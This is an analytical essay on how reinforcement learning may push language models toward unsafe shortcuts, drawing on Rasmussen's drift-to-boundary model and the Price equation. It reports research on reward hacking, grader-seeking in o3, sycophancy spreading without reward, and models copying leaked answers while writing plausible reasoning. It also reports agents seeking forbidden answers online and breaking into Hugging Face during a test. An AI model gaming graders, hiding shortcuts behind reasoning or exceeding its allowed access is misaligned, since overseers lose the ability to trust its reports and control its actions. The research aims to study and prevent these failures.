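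The hot stove effect can occur alongside the neglect of rare events, although it looks like the opposite. Most crews have no accident and come to rely on the shortcut, while the few that have an accident avoid the shortcut from then on. Few crews therefore behave in a way that reflects the true odds. The hot stove effect offers little protection at Rasmussen's safety boundary, because it begins only after the accident. If the accident is irreversible, as when a ship capsizes, the crew may have no chance to apply the lesson.

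Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias, because the learner keeps trying an option after early bad luck. But the learner also stays longer with options that are truly bad. The slow crews with the shortcut face a related trade-off.

### Warnings, reasoning and simulated accidents

A crew can learn that an accident is possible without having one. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, reading the odds led most students to avoid the gamble that could lose 32. Official warnings and stories about other ships similarly give a crew information that its own trials would take years to provide. But drivers who had paid for a detachable panel also knew about theft, and they stayed cautious for only about two weeks. Warnings may therefore need to be repeated, as Rasmussen thought safety campaigns did.

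Basic REINFORCE cannot learn from a warning, because it learns only from the rewards for its own actions. Language models are less limited. The invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used changed o3's behavior without o3 having to discover by trial what the grader rewarded. A model can also have been trained on a lot of text about accidents before reinforcement learning begins. The human results give some reason to doubt that this knowledge would still guide its behavior after thousands of rewarded shortcuts.

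People can also reason about causes. If a crew makes ten choices during a loading and finishes early, they may know that moving the ramp saved the time. A version of REINFORCE that receives one reward at the end of an episode spreads the credit evenly over all earlier steps, so all ten choices become more probable after a good result. The effects of crediting irrelevant choices cancel out only over many episodes. Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally slow even when it succeeded, and that this version was especially slow. A crew that reasons well can therefore find the effort gradient from one or two trials. They could in principle foresee the accident in the same way, but everybody on the deck can see the time saved and may not be able to see the state of the other defences.

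Developers can remedy this by making rare events common during training. Suppose a simulator causes an accident in one of every ten uses of the shortcut instead of one in 1,000. To keep the average correct, the program multiplies the reward by 0.01 after an accident and by 1.11 otherwise. The expected value is still 0.5, but the chance that 200 uses contain no accident falls from 82 per cent to less than one in a billion. The standard error of the average over 200 uses falls from 1.12 to 0.13, so nearly every sample shows that the shortcut is worse than the careful method.

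Airlines do something similar when pilots practise engine failures in a simulator, so the remedy is not limited to machines. In either setting, somebody must already know which accident to simulate, and the correction also needs a fair estimate of how often it happens. For the Herald, somebody would have had to assemble the tree of causes before the ship sailed.

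## What in training plays the part of cost and effort?

The crews in the loading examples had a single reward, which covered everything that a shortcut saved. Rasmussen instead separated the cost gradient, which management supplies, from the effort gradient, which workers identify for themselves. His wording implies, though he did not say so, that the effort gradient would still exist if management stopped pressing. For example, a deckhand on a fixed wage whom nobody hurries still saves himself a walk if he doesn't check the bow doors.

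A counterpart of the effort gradient in training should therefore push the learner toward less work, even when the developers' reward gives no advantage to doing less.

The cost gradient has a clear counterpart in the reward or the loss, which developers choose, apply from outside and can change whenever they like. The match is imperfect, since Rasmussen's managers wanted efficiency in particular and most rewards are for correct answers, but in both cases the pressure comes from the people in charge.

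Effort is harder to match with something in training, because a worker who skips a check benefits directly, whereas a language model that writes less reasoning saves the developer's computing time. The policy-gradient update doesn't account for that time unless someone includes it in the reward. Four things might still play the part of effort: a penalty for length, a preference for simple policies, the initial advantage of familiar behaviour, and a habit of taking shortcuts left over from training.

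### A price for every token

Suppose a model can solve a problem carefully or by a shortcut. The careful method takes 2,000 tokens and passes the test 95 per cent of the time, while the shortcut takes 400 tokens and passes 85 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the developer subtracts a penalty c for every token, the average rewards are 0.95 − 2,000c and 0.85 − 400c. They are equal when 1,600c = 0.10, or c = 0.0000625.

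| Charge per token | Careful solution | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| 0.00005 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| 0.0000625 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 0.0001 | 0.750 | 0.810 |

At the threshold, saving 160 tokens offsets a one-percentage-point drop in the pass rate. Above it, the policy gradient favours a method that fails three times as often. Training combines cost and effort into one number, and the developer sets the exchange rate between them. A ferry company has less control, because it can put a price on a late departure but cannot decide how tiring the walk to the bow doors is.

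Some developers penalise longer outputs during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a linear length penalty, which favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a penalty that falls exponentially as the effort setting rises. Users later choose this setting, so they partly control the trade-off between length and correctness, within a range that the developer fixed during training. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that Kimi K3's developers penalise runs that exceed a token budget for the problem, while Inkling's developers penalise every token.

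Training can also penalize an agent for doing too little work rather than too much. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of 0.1 when an agent stops before making a minimum number of tool calls.

### What a length charge removes

A penalty on length applies equally to padding and useful checks. In *Leash* (2025), a length penalty that adjusted itself during training cut the average response from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. The number of phrases such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell from 9.38 to 3.69 per response. Both fell by about 60 per cent, so the model lost checks roughly in proportion to the rest of its text.

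The clearest case of harm is in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares training runs of a model that writes queries for a recommendation system. The runs started from the same policy. One rewarded only the quality of the query, and another also penalized length, whether or not the query was good.

| | Query quality | Hard failures | Median reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.5 per cent | 8.5 per cent | 52 tokens |
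| Reward for quality only | 73.2 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 62 tokens |
| Quality reward and length charge | 64.8 per cent | 10.5 per cent | None |

Partway through training, the run with the penalty looked like a success, with quality at 72.8 per cent and median reasoning down to 6 tokens. With further training, the share of answers with any visible reasoning fell from 72 to 0.2 per cent, and the model ended up slightly worse than the baseline. A developer who checked only partway through would have seen a large reduction in reasoning with almost no loss of quality, much as a shipping company might see large savings and almost no harm in the months before an accident.

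*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) found a smaller drop in performance in an agent that judges code. A continuous length penalty cut the agent's median number of turns from 10 to 7, and its rate of successful "hacks", which here seems to mean breaking faulty programs, fell from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent.

The effect of a length penalty depends heavily on which attempts the developer applies it to. If it applies to wrong answers too, attempts at a problem the model never solves differ in score only because of their length. At 0.0001 per token, a failure of 400 tokens scores −0.04 and a failure of 2,000 tokens scores −0.20, so training teaches the model to give up quickly. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that training is more stable when the penalty applies only to correct answers. *Beyond the Verdict* restricts the penalty further, to long, high-scoring attempts at problems where at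 least a quarter of the attempts share the top score. This shortened responses and avoided a late decline in reward that occurred without length control.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty for tool use early in training can make a model avoid tools altogether before it has learned when they help. This resembles the hot stove effect, with the developer's penalty in place of the bad experience.

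Other experiments found little or no harm. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) penalized agents 0.001 or 0.005 for every token of planning. The agents planned less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed, possibly because they had already absorbed the planning into their ordinary choices. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that reasoning models check their work too much and should check only where errors are likely. If so, a model that checks less is not necessarily less reliable.

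Shorter reasoning may also give people less to inspect. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models under several kinds of length pressure, 15 settings in all. They measured how much a model's reasoning helped an observer predict its answers to related questions. This measure fell significantly in 11 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent. One model, Olmo3-7B, originally decided whether a patient had diabetes almost entirely from the glucose level. After training to a target length, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its consistency had fallen from 99.4 to 83.5 per cent. A different model's reasoning, however, became 65 per cent shorter and slightly more informative. The models' reasoning also usually revealed when a user's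 opinion or a misleading cue had changed the answer, except under very heavy compression.

Developers can also set separate penalties or rewards for different kinds of reasoning. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the penalty according to what each piece of reasoning does and describes an earlier method that adds a reward for useful reflection.

A length penalty pushes a model toward less work only until the developers remove it. Without the penalty, the recommendation model's reasoning grew from 52 to 62 tokens. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found that final answers grew rapidly without a length penalty, because the reward favoured longer ones. The penalty is therefore a second cost gradient, measured in units of effort.

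### A preference for simple policies

Some of what training favours comes from the network's structure rather than from a term in the reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random position in the rest.

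Training went through distinct stages. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and took the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Each stage had lower regret than the one before, where regret is the gap between the best possible average reward and the policy's average reward.

Elliott and colleagues measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby parameter values perform almost equally well, so the policy does not need precise ones. It averaged 29.5, 125.5 and 328.3 in the three stages. The team had picked this set of runs because the stages were most common there. Under other settings, the mouse sometimes skipped a stage.

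Their theory explains the order by treating learning as a competition between policies. After n episodes, the policy with the lowest value of

F = n × regret + complexity × log n

is ahead, apart from smaller terms. The weight on regret grows in proportion to n, but the weight on complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy can therefore lead at first, and a better, more complex one overtakes it later. If the complexity differs by 96, the gap between the first two stages, and the regret by an invented 0.1, the lead changes after about 8,700 episodes. If the regret differs by only 0.01, it changes after about 112,000. A simple policy that is nearly as good as its rival can thus survive for a very long time.

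This preference for simple policies is a serious candidate because it exists even when developers do not reward simplicity. It arises because simple policies take up more of the parameter space. The reward still has some influence, since the complexity measure depends on the shape of the regret. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely it applies to SGD, but the stages appeared in the predicted order.

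A simple policy can take a lot of effort. A mouse that moves only up or left never reaches cheese that lies below it or to its right, and it bumps against the walls until the episode times out, so the simplest policy takes the most steps. Developers can penalise those steps with the discount factor, γ. Cheese reached at step T earns γ^(T−1), so ten extra steps reduce the reward by 18 per cent at γ = 0.98 and by 26 per cent at γ = 0.97. In the experiments, mice with a lower γ reached the second stage sooner because the larger penalty on time drove them out of the simple policy. In this case, saving effort favoured a less simple policy.

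The order is also the reverse of Rasmussen's. An experienced crew starts with a full procedure and drops parts of it, whereas the mouse began with a crude rule and added to it. There was some simplification within the second and third stages, when the complexity estimate fell slowly, but the network's representation of the mouse's behaviour changed while the behaviour itself hardly did. The preference for simplicity therefore arises without a penalty set by the developer, as the test requires, but it is not reliably connected with less work.

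### The head start of familiar behaviour

Reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour a model tries, and the model mostly tries what it already tends to do. Suppose two shortcuts each earn a reward of 1.0 and the careful method earns 0.8. If the model currently uses one shortcut 5 per cent of the time and the other 0.5 per cent, training reinforces the familiar shortcut ten times as strongly, on average, as the unfamiliar one. The familiar shortcut will nearly always become the model's usual method.

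In an appendix to *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) varied how easily a model could exploit a leaked answer. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems that included the correct answer as a hint, either as the number itself or as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. With the plain number, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each additional operation in the hint delayed this, but the model ended close to the maximum reward with every version.

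A model presumably copies a plain number by accident more often than it works out a disguised one, so the plain hint would have a head start. But the disguised hint is also harder to use, so the experiment doesn't separate familiarity from difficulty. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) comes closer to testing familiarity. It trained agents on prompts in which an irrelevant cue tended to accompany tasks that needed a certain tool. The agents learned to rely on the cue more readily when its meaning already suited the tool. The shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80 per cent, so prior association alone was not enough.

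The head start cannot act as an effort gradient because it produces no push of its own. If every method earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and so would the average push, however common one method already was. In Frank's formula, the head start is part of the metric, not the force. Developers can turn familiarity into a force by adding a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, but this too is something they supply.

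Familiar behaviour is also not necessarily easy. A model that usually writes long answers is more likely to write another one, just as a crew that has always checked the doors is more likely to check them again. The crew's habit works against migration until somebody begins to skip the check.

### Shortcuts carried into deployment

Training can also leave a model with a habit that persists when nobody is calculating a reward, just as a worker who learned the job under a hurried foreman may keep hurrying after the foreman leaves.

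Reward hacking, as in Geodesic's toy model, could create such a habit. Wang, Joshi and colleagues studied cases where reward hacking can't be seen in the visible reasoning. In one environment, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was disguised as the problem's ID number. The trained model copied the number and wrote a plausible solution around it. When the team replaced the number with a wrong one, the model's performance collapsed.

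Their detection method measures effort. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately, and plot the reward it earns against the share of reasoning used. The score is the area under this curve. A model that can earn the reward after a tenth of its reasoning scores about 0.9, and one that needs nine tenths scores about 0.1. A high score means that most of the written reasoning was unnecessary for the answer.

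To imitate deployment, the researchers gave trained models a mixture of problems with and without leaked answers. The models still used the leaks. In mathematics, the effort score identified the hacked answers with an F1 score near 1.0, where 1 means that a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. A second language model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In programming, the effort score reached about 0.6 and the second model less than 0.1.

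Reasoning length didn't distinguish models that cheated from models that didn't, because it changed in much the same way in both. This is a weakness in the token example, where 400 tokens stood for less effort than 2,000. A length penalty applies to visible text, and a model can write a long solution after taking a short route to the answer.

The habit can therefore involve less work and operate in deployment without a current reward, but it comes from the earlier reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a controlled comparison on a task where the model must infer a general rule. One run used an automatic checker that could pass an answer without a genuine rule, and the other used a stricter checker. In the run with the weak checker, the model's score on that checker kept rising while its score on the strict one levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 reward points.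 In the strict run, the gap stayed near zero. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) adds that models trained with loopholes lose reasoning ability, so they may no longer be able to use the careful method, a difficulty that a work crew can also have after skipping a procedure for years.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that guessing and then checking is a rational policy whenever only the final answer is rewarded. The experiment with two checkers supports this for the task it used. In Rasmussen's terms, the habit of guessing and checking is a lasting effect of the cost gradient, because management created it and then stopped watching.

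Shortcuts do not always reduce work, either. Sun and colleagues tested eight models at different effort settings on software problems whose project history contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9 per cent of tasks at the low setting and on 75.0 per cent at "xhigh", the second-highest level they describe. After the team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1 per cent of tasks at the low setting and 68.2 per cent at xhigh. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* also reports more shortcuts when gpt-5-mini reasoned at greater length. Searching for an answer takes work, and these models did more of it when they had more computation available. An agent at a low setting might therefore be safer in this respect. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, judged low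 settings favourably after 840 runs in which an agent could hit a target only by using a forbidden tool. The low setting used about 43 per cent fewer output tokens.

### Do models avoid work that nobody charges for?

Trained models often keep working when more work is pointless, which they should not do if they had an effort gradient of their own. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, so the models did not cut their work short when a task was easy. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched a source that returned nothing of value. They rated the results useless, but even after five such ratings they rarely stopped to answer unless they had been given help, such as a stated budget.

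The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). They offered 20 models a choice between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and made them carry out the version they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same output length. This difference was larger in more capable models, and its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering.

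A general tendency to save tokens cannot explain this, because the models avoided creative tasks of the same length less. The team also sees no obvious reason why developers would have trained models to avoid tedious work, since many customers want models to do it. The finding is therefore the closest thing to an effort gradient that belongs to the model. The preference's origin is uncertain because the team could not test models before their final stages of training. The models may have learned it from text by people who dislike tedious tasks such as sorting lists.

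The experiment also concerns which task a model picks, whereas Rasmussen's argument depends on people doing the same task less carefully. Even if models did that too, the preference would affect training only through the actions the model tries, as any other initial tendency would. A direct test would reward quick and careful work equally, with no penalty for length, and check whether quick work became more common. The average policy-gradient update would then be zero, so a consistent shift toward quick work across many runs would have to come from something other than the reward.

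## Why would a learner migrate toward unsafe behaviour that nobody rewards?

Both gradients in Rasmussen's diagram lead to the safety boundary, even though nobody at a ferry company wants a ship to capsize. In the diagram, three limits enclose a region, so a point that moves in a straight line away from two of them can leave the region only through the third.

The argument that moving away from two boundaries must lead to the third fails in a space with more than two dimensions. In three dimensions, the simplest enclosed region has four faces, and a point moving away from two of them may leave through either of the others. A region can also be open on one side, so the point may never reach a boundary. Real work varies in far more than three ways, and a large language model has billions of parameters.

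Suppose the safety margin shrinks fastest in one direction, and training pushes the learner in a random direction unrelated to it. In d dimensions, a push of length 1 typically moves the learner by 1/√d along any given axis, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.001 in a million. The movement is as likely to widen the margin as to narrow it. A reward unrelated to safety therefore gives little reason to expect migration toward the boundary. Such migration requires some link between what training reinforces and what is unsafe.

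Behaviour that the reward does not constrain can still change a great deal. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the odd and sometimes seemingly nonsensical language in some models' written reasoning. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic check supplies the reward, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Koller proved that RLVR puts no bound on how far the language can move from ordinary usage, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In experiments, the odd language appeared when a model had to learn reasoning that could not be elicited from the original model. But the proof does not show that anything pushes the language away from ordinary usage, or which direction it will take.

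### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for language model training, which helps explain why a learner would migrate toward unsafe behaviour that nobody rewards.

For each possible answer, let p be its probability before an update and ωp its probability afterwards. Let s be the answer's trait score, which is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, or any other number that measures the trait. Before the update, the trait's average level T is the average of s. Afterwards it is the average of ωs, still weighted by the old probabilities. The change is

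ΔT = average of ωs − average of s

The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, so the average of ω is 1, and multiplying the last term by it changes nothing:

ΔT = average of ωs − (average of ω)(average of s) = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user and that an update raises their probability by a fifth, so ω is 1.2 for these answers. Their share rises to 12 per cent, the share of other answers falls from 90 to 88 per cent, and the covariance is 0.02.

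The reward does not appear in this equation, so flattery can become more common without being rewarded. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, and that 15 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones flatter the user. The developers reward only correctness, and an update raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 70 per cent. Each correct answer becomes 1.4 times as likely, whether or not it flatters. The share of answers that flatter rises from 10 per cent to 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12 per cent, the same increase as before.

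Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it with the work of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who in 1959 began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

In the flattery example, hitchhiking can spread flattery to at most 15 per cent of answers. By then every answer is correct, so the reward for correctness no longer favours some answers over others. Hitchhiking also cannot spread a trait that no answer has. An unsafe habit could spread beyond such a limit only if its association with correct answers grew stronger during training, or if something else favoured it among the correct answers.

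### Practices that workers copy

The same bookkeeping works for people who copy one another. Let z measure some aspect of a crew's practice, and let w be the number of newcomers who copy that crew. The average number, w̄, need not be 1, and a copy may differ from the original by Δz. The change in the average practice is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + (average of wΔz)/w̄

The equation's first term is selection and its second is transmission. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), which gives the equation in this form, treats it as accounting rather than a law of evolution. The equation holds for any group of people who copy one another, so it cannot by itself show that a group will become less safe.

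Selection leads toward the boundary in Rasmussen's layout only when the practices that people copy most tend to have thinner safety margins, which somebody could check. Suppose three crews have margins of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the crews with thinner margins load faster. One newcomer copies the first crew, two copy the second and three copy the third, so the average margin falls from 0.5 among the old crews to 0.4 among the newcomers. Now suppose instead that the fastest crew owes its speed to a better ramp and has the widest margin. Three newcomers copy that crew, two copy the middle crew and one copies the crew at 0.2, so the average rises to 0.6.

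Transmission matters because people change what they copy. A newcomer may learn what a crew does without learning why, and drop a precaution that seems to have no purpose. If every copy loses 0.1 of margin, the average falls to 0.3 in the first case. In the second it falls back to 0.5, which cancels the benefit of the better ramp. In both cases, some newcomers end up with a margin of 0.1, thinner than any crew had before. Selection alone could not produce that margin, because it only changes how common existing practices are. Transmission can also widen margins, if newcomers follow the manual and restore checks that experienced crews have dropped.

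People also seldom copy everything from one person. *Mentors and Recombinators* (2022) models learners who may take different traits from different mentors. In the model, one trait spreads faster than a rival exactly when the people who have it earn more on average, including what they earn through their other traits. A habit of leaving the bow doors open could therefore spread because the crews that have it also have an excellent plan for stowing trucks. Copying from different mentors should eventually separate the habit from the plan. Once many crews use the plan and close the doors, leaving them open no longer goes with higher earnings.

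For traits of a language model's text, the transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is flattering no matter which version of the model writes it. The term may not be zero for a trait that researchers read from the model's internal activity, because training may change how the model represents that trait.

### Following wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of earning a reward, and a trait that had no effect on the reward. The team trained the learner with GRPO for 2,000 updates. The trait spread when it tended to accompany high quality and declined when it tended to accompany low quality. Because the list of answers was finite, the team could calculate the covariance exactly, and the equation reproduced how the trait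 changed throughout training.

Their next experiment was about sycophancy, meaning here the tendency to adopt an answer because a user suggests it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Most prompts included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In separate runs, the hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and a control run had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. They repeated each condition three times.

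The sycophancy test used 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. A score of 1 would mean that the model always followed the hint. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint. After training with less accurate hints or none, the score stayed near zero.

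The result makes sense for a model that is poor at arithmetic. With four options, a guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so following a hint that is right equally often does not help, while following one that is right 50 per cent of the time doubles the expected reward. Following hints therefore caused some of the correct answers, whereas floppy ears did not make foxes tamer. This makes the experiment closer to a learned shortcut than to pure hitchhiking, of which the artificial learner is a clearer example.

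The team estimated the covariance at every update by generating answers with the old version of the model and calculating how probable those answers were under the new one. They added up these estimates to predict the change in sycophancy. In every condition, the average prediction at the end of training was within 0.033 of the change measured directly from separate answers.

### Features inside the model

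A third experiment tracked traits that an observer could not read from the text. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Soubki and colleagues applied one with 32,768 features to the twelfth layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and trained the model for 20 steps on mathematical word problems. They followed the five features whose initial activity correlated most positively with reward, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation.

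Training changed only the layers after the twelfth, so the same text always produced the same features and the transmission term was zero. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation generally became less active. The controls stayed close to their starting levels overall, though some moved for a while. Predicted and measured changes between successive versions had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02. A perfect match would give 1 for both.

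This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation is an identity and an exact measurement would agree with it whatever the model had learned. The experiments do confirm that a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance, which was not guaranteed because ω can vary enormously for long answers. A feature's initial correlation with reward generally indicated which way the feature would move, and this finding is more informative than the fit.

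Even that correlation did not indicate how far a feature would move. The features levelled off after three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving, so extending the early trend would have given a wrong prediction for the end of the run. Soubki and colleagues therefore present the equation as a way to account for changes between two versions of a model, not as a forecast. The factor ω compares the model after an update with the model before it, so nobody knows it before the update. A forecast would need a further assumption about how the policy and its correlations will change.

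Freezing the first twelve layers kept the meaning of the features fixed, but the team acknowledges that developers may be unable to do this in a realistic training run. If they train the whole model, a feature that once indicated deception might come to indicate something else, so an observer would need to recalibrate the measurement as training went on.

### Behaviour that shares parameters

In the run where half of the hints were wrong, the model earned nothing for following a wrong one. Yet on the test, where every hint was wrong, it followed nearly all of them. It could not tell right hints from wrong ones without doing the arithmetic, so it followed both out of the same habit. The covariance describes how this habit spread to the test questions but does not explain why. The habit spread because a model uses many of the same parameters in different situations, so an update that strengthens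 a behaviour in one situation may strengthen it in others.

Suppose a model can take a shortcut when it writes programs or gives medical advice. Its logit for the shortcut is u + v₁ in programming and u + v₂ in medical advice, where u is a shared parameter and v₁ and v₂ are separate. Developers mistakenly reward the shortcut in programming and do no training on medical advice. Each update raises u and v₁ by the same amount, so the logit for programming rises twice as fast as the one for medical advice. If the model at first takes the shortcut 5 per cent of the time in both situations, and training raises that to 95 per cent in programming, the rate in medical advice rises to 50 per cent without any reward there.

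A short calculation gives the general form. For a small policy-gradient step, the change in a trait is approximately

ΔT ≈ learning rate × average of [A(b) × k(a, b) × s(a)]

Here b is an answer that the model gave in training, and A(b) is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeded the average. The answer a responds to whichever prompt an observer is interested in, and s(a) is its trait score. The factor k(a, b) measures how much an update that makes b more probable also makes a more probable. In the example, k is half as large between programming and medical advice as within programming. Training cannot change the trait on a new kind of prompt if k is zero between every training answer and every answer to that kind of prompt, but it can change the trait a great deal, in either direction, if k is large.

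Experiments have found models moving toward unsafe behaviour that nobody rewarded. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracked a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, an open language model, during reinforcement learning that let it exploit loopholes. The study measured both the rate of reward hacking and misaligned behaviour on a set of evaluations. The most egregious examples of misalignment came from runs that used a prompt, but some runs that first trained the model on invented documents had a higher overall rate. How much cheating in training carries over into misconduct elsewhere therefore depends heavily on how the model learns about the loophole, which is a reason not to expect a fixed ratio between the two.

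If shared parameters carry an unwanted behaviour, keeping the parameters separate should contain it. Cloud (2026) tested such a method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. A monitor flags training samples that seem to exploit a faulty reward, and updates from those samples can change only a set of extra parameters, which the developers later delete. In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, this reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour while preserving the models' improvement on the intended tasks.

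The monitor in these experiments made systematic errors, so some exploitation must have gone unflagged and reached the ordinary parameters. The deletion still worked, which suggests that flagged and unflagged cases relied on much the same mechanism. The method would be harder to apply to a shipping company, because a crew cannot store the habits of a hurried week separately and discard them afterwards.

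### What varied training favours

The Price equation doesn't explain why some traits covary with reinforcement and others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. The aim is to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with ones that researchers can compare and test. The team verified the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

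A fixed budget of 10,000 updates illustrates the reason. If all of them come from one environment, a skill useful only there and a strategy useful anywhere each receive 10,000 updates. If the developers divide the budget equally among 100 environments, each local skill receives 100 updates, but the general strategy still receives 10,000, provided that what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the rest. In the formula above, k between environments is large for the general strategy and small for the local skills.

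*Physics of RL* analyses this in a toy model. In each environment, a learner reasons about reward with some probability and otherwise relies on a local skill. Its average reward is what the two approaches earn, weighted by how often it uses each. Training can change how often the learner reasons about reward, how well that reasoning works and how good the local skill is. The less often the learner reasons about reward at the start, the more environments it takes for this approach to win out. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

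This result depends on two assumptions. Reasoning about reward must at first earn more reward on average than the local skills do, and it must carry over between environments at least as well. If learning each task takes a model less effort than thinking about the grader, the prediction may fail. The general strategy also need not be unsafe. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments, so varied training should favour it too.

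### Evidence on reward-seeking

Reward-seeking can plausibly lead to unrewarded misconduct because a reward-seeking model can behave differently whenever its beliefs about the grader change. In the experiment with o3 and the promise, Højmark and colleagues found that a version from late in the training run was much more sensitive to such beliefs than an early one. They took several precautions against the simpler explanation that the invented documents just made some behaviours more prominent.

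As a precaution, the documents set the grader against another authority, which OpenAI says was either the user, the company's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, the authorities' influence stayed flat or changed comparatively little over the run. Reinforcement learning had thus mainly increased sensitivity to the grader, not to authority in general.

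Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests to earn reward. The documents shifted the original model's behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. Learning to cheat may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

A model's written reasoning does not fully reveal reward-seeking. On tests designed to elicit it, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but acted to satisfy one in 39 to 42 per cent. Rewarding good behaviour may not remove the trait. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a competent reward-seeker gives the same answers as a model with the intended aims and earns the same reward. The covariance between reward-seeking and reinforcement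 is then zero, so training does not tend to reduce the trait.

Alex Meinke, a co-author of both the o3 study and Trait Selection Decomposition, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). A model that declines to cheat because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Meinke illustrates the danger of reward-seeking with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded an attack on that company, and Meinke attributes the attack to a general pursuit of high reward. That explanation is reasonable, but the agents could also have learned a habit of breaking into systems on other cybersecurity tasks, and that habit could have carried over through shared parameters.

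A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, and thinks it aims to solve the task only in certain kinds of programming context. On this view, o3's behaviour is evidence against its being a pure reward optimiser. The commenter still expects that reinforcement learning could make capable models pursue something close to reward, with similar risks.

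vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 study on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its RLVR stage. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a course, on one model, but the original trend also came from a single training run. The null result shows that reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking. Less varied training or a less capable model might explain the difference, though the replication was not a test of either.

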